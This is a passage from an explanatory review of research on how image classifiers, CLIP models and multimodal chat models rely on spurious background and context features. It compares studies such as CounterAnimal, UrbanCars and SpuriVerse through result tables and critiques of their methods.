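The comparison changes more than the amount of data. ImageNet-21k's labels include many bird species, and the two versions of each Vision Transformer used different image augmentation in pretraining.

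Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tested the reverse case, where the shortcut is present but the object is missing. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes. Those for the hummingbird class, for example, show bird feeders without hummingbirds. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well a classifier's probability for each class separated images of the real object from these photographs, then averaged the scores over the classes.

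| | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, base | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k reduced reliance on harmful shortcuts, but fine-tuning on the standard classes undid 17% of that improvement for the Vision Transformer and 24% for ConvNeXt. Pretraining helped partly because some of the shortcuts, including bird feeders and flags, are themselves classes in ImageNet-21k, so a network trained to label them learns to distinguish a bird feeder from a hummingbird.

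Networks pretrained on more data without such labels did not do better. Two networks pretrained on LAION's 2 billion image-text pairs scored 0.879 and 0.912, although LAION is more than a hundred times the size of ImageNet-21k.

Different networks also tend to fail on the same classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy 89 models lost on each class when images showed the class's spurious features weakly rather than strongly. These losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

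### Animals on uncommon backgrounds

Most tests of reliance on spurious features are built from the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built one from the mistakes of CLIP. They collected animal photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then had a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION classify the photographs. For each animal on which the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points across backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background as the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background as the hard group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

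The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 30 percentage points lower on the harder backgrounds, and every other CLIP model in the study also did worse on them.

The table shows some of the others. The letters B, L and bigG stand for increasingly large Vision Transformers, and the number is the width of an image patch in pixels. DataComp-1B is a filtered dataset. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the factor by which the odds of a correct answer fall from the easy group to the hard one.

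| Network | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 2.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
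| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and better data make CLIP more robust, while more data alone does little. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the drop in accuracy by less than two points. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the test photographs were selected using a model trained on the smaller set.

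The benefit of larger networks is less certain. Drops in percentage points tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so researchers usually compute effective robustness from the odds of a correct answer. On that scale, the networks differ little. The harder backgrounds divided the odds by 2.0 to 2.5 for all 17 CLIP models other than the ViT-B/32 networks, which share the selecting model's architecture. The larger networks mostly recognized animals better on every background, and there is only weak evidence that backgrounds influenced them less.

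ImageNet-trained classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models on the hard group. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP models are not always more robust. But they chose the backgrounds on which a CLIP model did worst, which puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage. ImageNet-A was built from the errors of ImageNet-trained models, so it puts other ImageNet-trained models at a disadvantage.

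### How much of the drop comes from the background

A polar bear on grass may also be farther away, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain gray. If the backgrounds had caused the whole drop in accuracy, models should then have done equally well on both groups.

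Removing the backgrounds shrank the gap for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained. The gap barely changed for two other models, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a larger network trained on DFN-5B, another filtered dataset. Background reliance therefore cannot explain the whole gap for these two models and may explain very little of it.

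The method has some weaknesses. When an image had several possible cutouts, Rubinstein and colleagues used the one that gave the correct class the highest probability, which requires already knowing that class. They also enlarged the animal to fill the frame, so some of the reduction in the gap may come from the animal's larger size rather than from the removal of the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at individual errors instead. They hid groups of similar image patches from CLIP, measured how much each group contributed to the predicted class, and checked whether the important groups lay on the animal or in the background. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove only 6.2% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.3% on the hard ones. By this count, background-driven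 errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Many more errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This is probably an undercount, because when a model gives a photo of a jaguar nearly equal scores for "jaguar" and "cheetah", a little evidence from the background can determine the prediction even though the animal contributes most of the score.

Agarwal and colleagues also made a dataset called COVAR, in which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. They tested 18 CLIP models and found that larger ones were more accurate, but the share of their errors driven by the background was no smaller. Among models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rose from 59.7% for ViT-L/14 to 61.6% for ViT-bigG/14. The background drove 16.9% of errors for ViT-L/14 and 17.8% for ViT-bigG/14, or about 7% of all images for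 each model. Shrinking the objects within the image roughly doubled the share of errors driven by the background, to 35.5% for ViT-L/14 and 32.7% for ViT-bigG/14.

### A comparison of 194 models

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They tested 194 public image-text models zero-shot. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

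The study measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. CelebA has one shortcut, gender. The UrbanCars task is to tell urban cars from country cars. Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so the background and the object are both shortcuts. The eight UrbanCars groups cover every combination of car, background and object.

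The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The number of patches depends on image resolution and patch size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

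A model's number of parameters is strongly related to its ImageNet accuracy but almost unrelated to its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The relationship between the amount of training data and accuracy weakens much less from ImageNet to UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy also predicts worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars poorly, with a correlation of only 0.27. Three models within two points of each other on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

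Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps when the context is right. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the extra object both matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The second correlation is still positive, so larger models tended to do slightly better even on the conflicting images. When only the background conflicted, the correlation was 0.49, so the extra object accounts for most of the decline.

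### Matched comparisons

Correlations across such varied models can mislead, because larger models are often also trained on more data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared 26 pairs of models, drawn from 11 sets within which the models differed only in network size. On average, the larger model in a pair scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst group of CelebA and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of UrbanCars.

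The ImageNet gain appears in 25 of the 26 pairs. The UrbanCars loss is inconsistent, with 12 pairs improving, 13 getting worse and one staying the same. Much of that loss comes from SigLIP and its successor, SigLIP 2. In the published figures, the nine SigLIP pairs lost an average of 14.9 points, while the other 17 pairs gained an average of 1.5. Results could also vary widely within a set, as with four CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on LAION-2B, which scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%. Adding parameters therefore doesn't reliably help on UrbanCars, but these comparisons don't establish that it generally hurts.

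Data quality made a larger difference in some cases. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered one of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the averages come from different network architectures, and comparisons between other pairs of datasets give different results.

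| Training data | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B, curated | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B, unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B, filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B, unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

DataComp-1B was filtered from a pool like CommonPool-1B. Models trained on it did far better on CelebA but no better on UrbanCars, the reverse of the pattern in the first two rows. Curation can evidently help a great deal, but which shortcuts it weakens depends on how the curators choose the images. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's robustness depends more on where its training images come from than on how many there are.

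### Why prompts matter for worst-group accuracy

A zero-shot classifier has no training examples for setting the boundary between two classes, so the boundary depends on the wording of the prompts. Sarridis and colleagues described urban cars as "compact", "sports" and "sedan", and country cars as "truck", "jeep" and "pickup". If a model matches the country words more readily to any vehicle, it will misclassify urban cars for reasons unrelated to the scenery.

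Rubinstein and colleagues instead compared each image with the names of specific car models, then sorted those names into urban and country. With these prompts, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 87.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. With Sarridis and colleagues' prompts, models trained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7%. That average includes weaker networks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that prompt wording matters a lot.

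Sarridis and colleagues repeated their tests with 80 different prompt templates. The correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is small but statistically significant for 194 models. The correlation between the amount of data and the same accuracy measure was 0.49. The overall pattern held, but changing a template changes the phrase around a class name and may leave the name itself the same.

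The study also covers only two tests of bias, and UrbanCars consists of artificial composites. It doesn't show how a larger network would behave after fine-tuning, a setting in which Ghosal and colleagues found that size could help.

### How larger models can resist distractors and still fail the worst group

Dreyer and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about larger models. They tested four CLIP Vision Transformers, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, and found that the larger ones were consistently better at telling real members of a class from images that matched the class name for a misleading reason.

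This can be true even if larger models do no better on the worst group of UrbanCars, because AUROC depends only on whether real examples score higher than misleading ones. Worst-group accuracy also depends on where the line between the classes falls.

Suppose a model's score for "country car" minus its score for "urban car" is

$$a\,y+b\,s+c.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a country car and $-1$ for an urban one, $s$ is 1 for country surroundings and $-1$ for urban ones, and $c$ is a constant bias from the wording of the prompts. The model answers "country" when the total is positive. Let the small model have $a=1.2$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, and the large one $a=3$, $b=1.5$ and $c=2$.

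| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Country car, country surroundings | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Country car, urban surroundings | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Urban car, country surroundings | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Urban car, urban surroundings | −2.2 | −2.5 |

The large model relies less on the surroundings relative to the car, since its $b/a$ is 0.5, compared with 0.83 for the small model. It also separates the two conflicting groups by 3 points instead of 0.4, so it would have the higher AUROC if the scores included some noise. But it classifies every urban car in a country setting as a country car, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, while the small model classifies all four groups correctly. Changing the prompts or moving the decision threshold would fix these errors without changing the large model's representation.

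The tests also pose different problems. Dreyer and colleagues used images that do not belong to the named class, and a model that recognizes objects better can reject these images more easily. In UrbanCars, the car is always present, and the model has to weigh it against two conflicting cues. Larger models in Dreyer's study were also better at rejecting unrelated images, so at least part of their advantage may come from better recognition in general.

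### Models that answer questions about images

Size has also had mixed effects in multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, began with 11,225 questions from existing tests that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that a spurious feature seemed to have caused, such as concluding that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. For each of these errors, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without. They kept the question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation.

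The table compares models from the same family on the original photographs, the generated images with the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same sources. Guessing would give 40.7%.

| | Original photographs | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
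| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

The larger Llama was better at ordinary questions and worse at misleading ones, while the two Qwen models differed little. On the original photographs, the two Llama models differed by only eight answers out of 124. GPT-4o scored low on these photographs because the researchers chose questions it had failed. On the generated images, it did twice as well as GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

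Training on misleading examples helped much more than adding parameters. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images involving some of the spurious correlations, then tested it on photographs involving others. Its accuracy on the photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. The researchers suggest the model had been using some of the same shortcuts to answer ordinary questions correctly.
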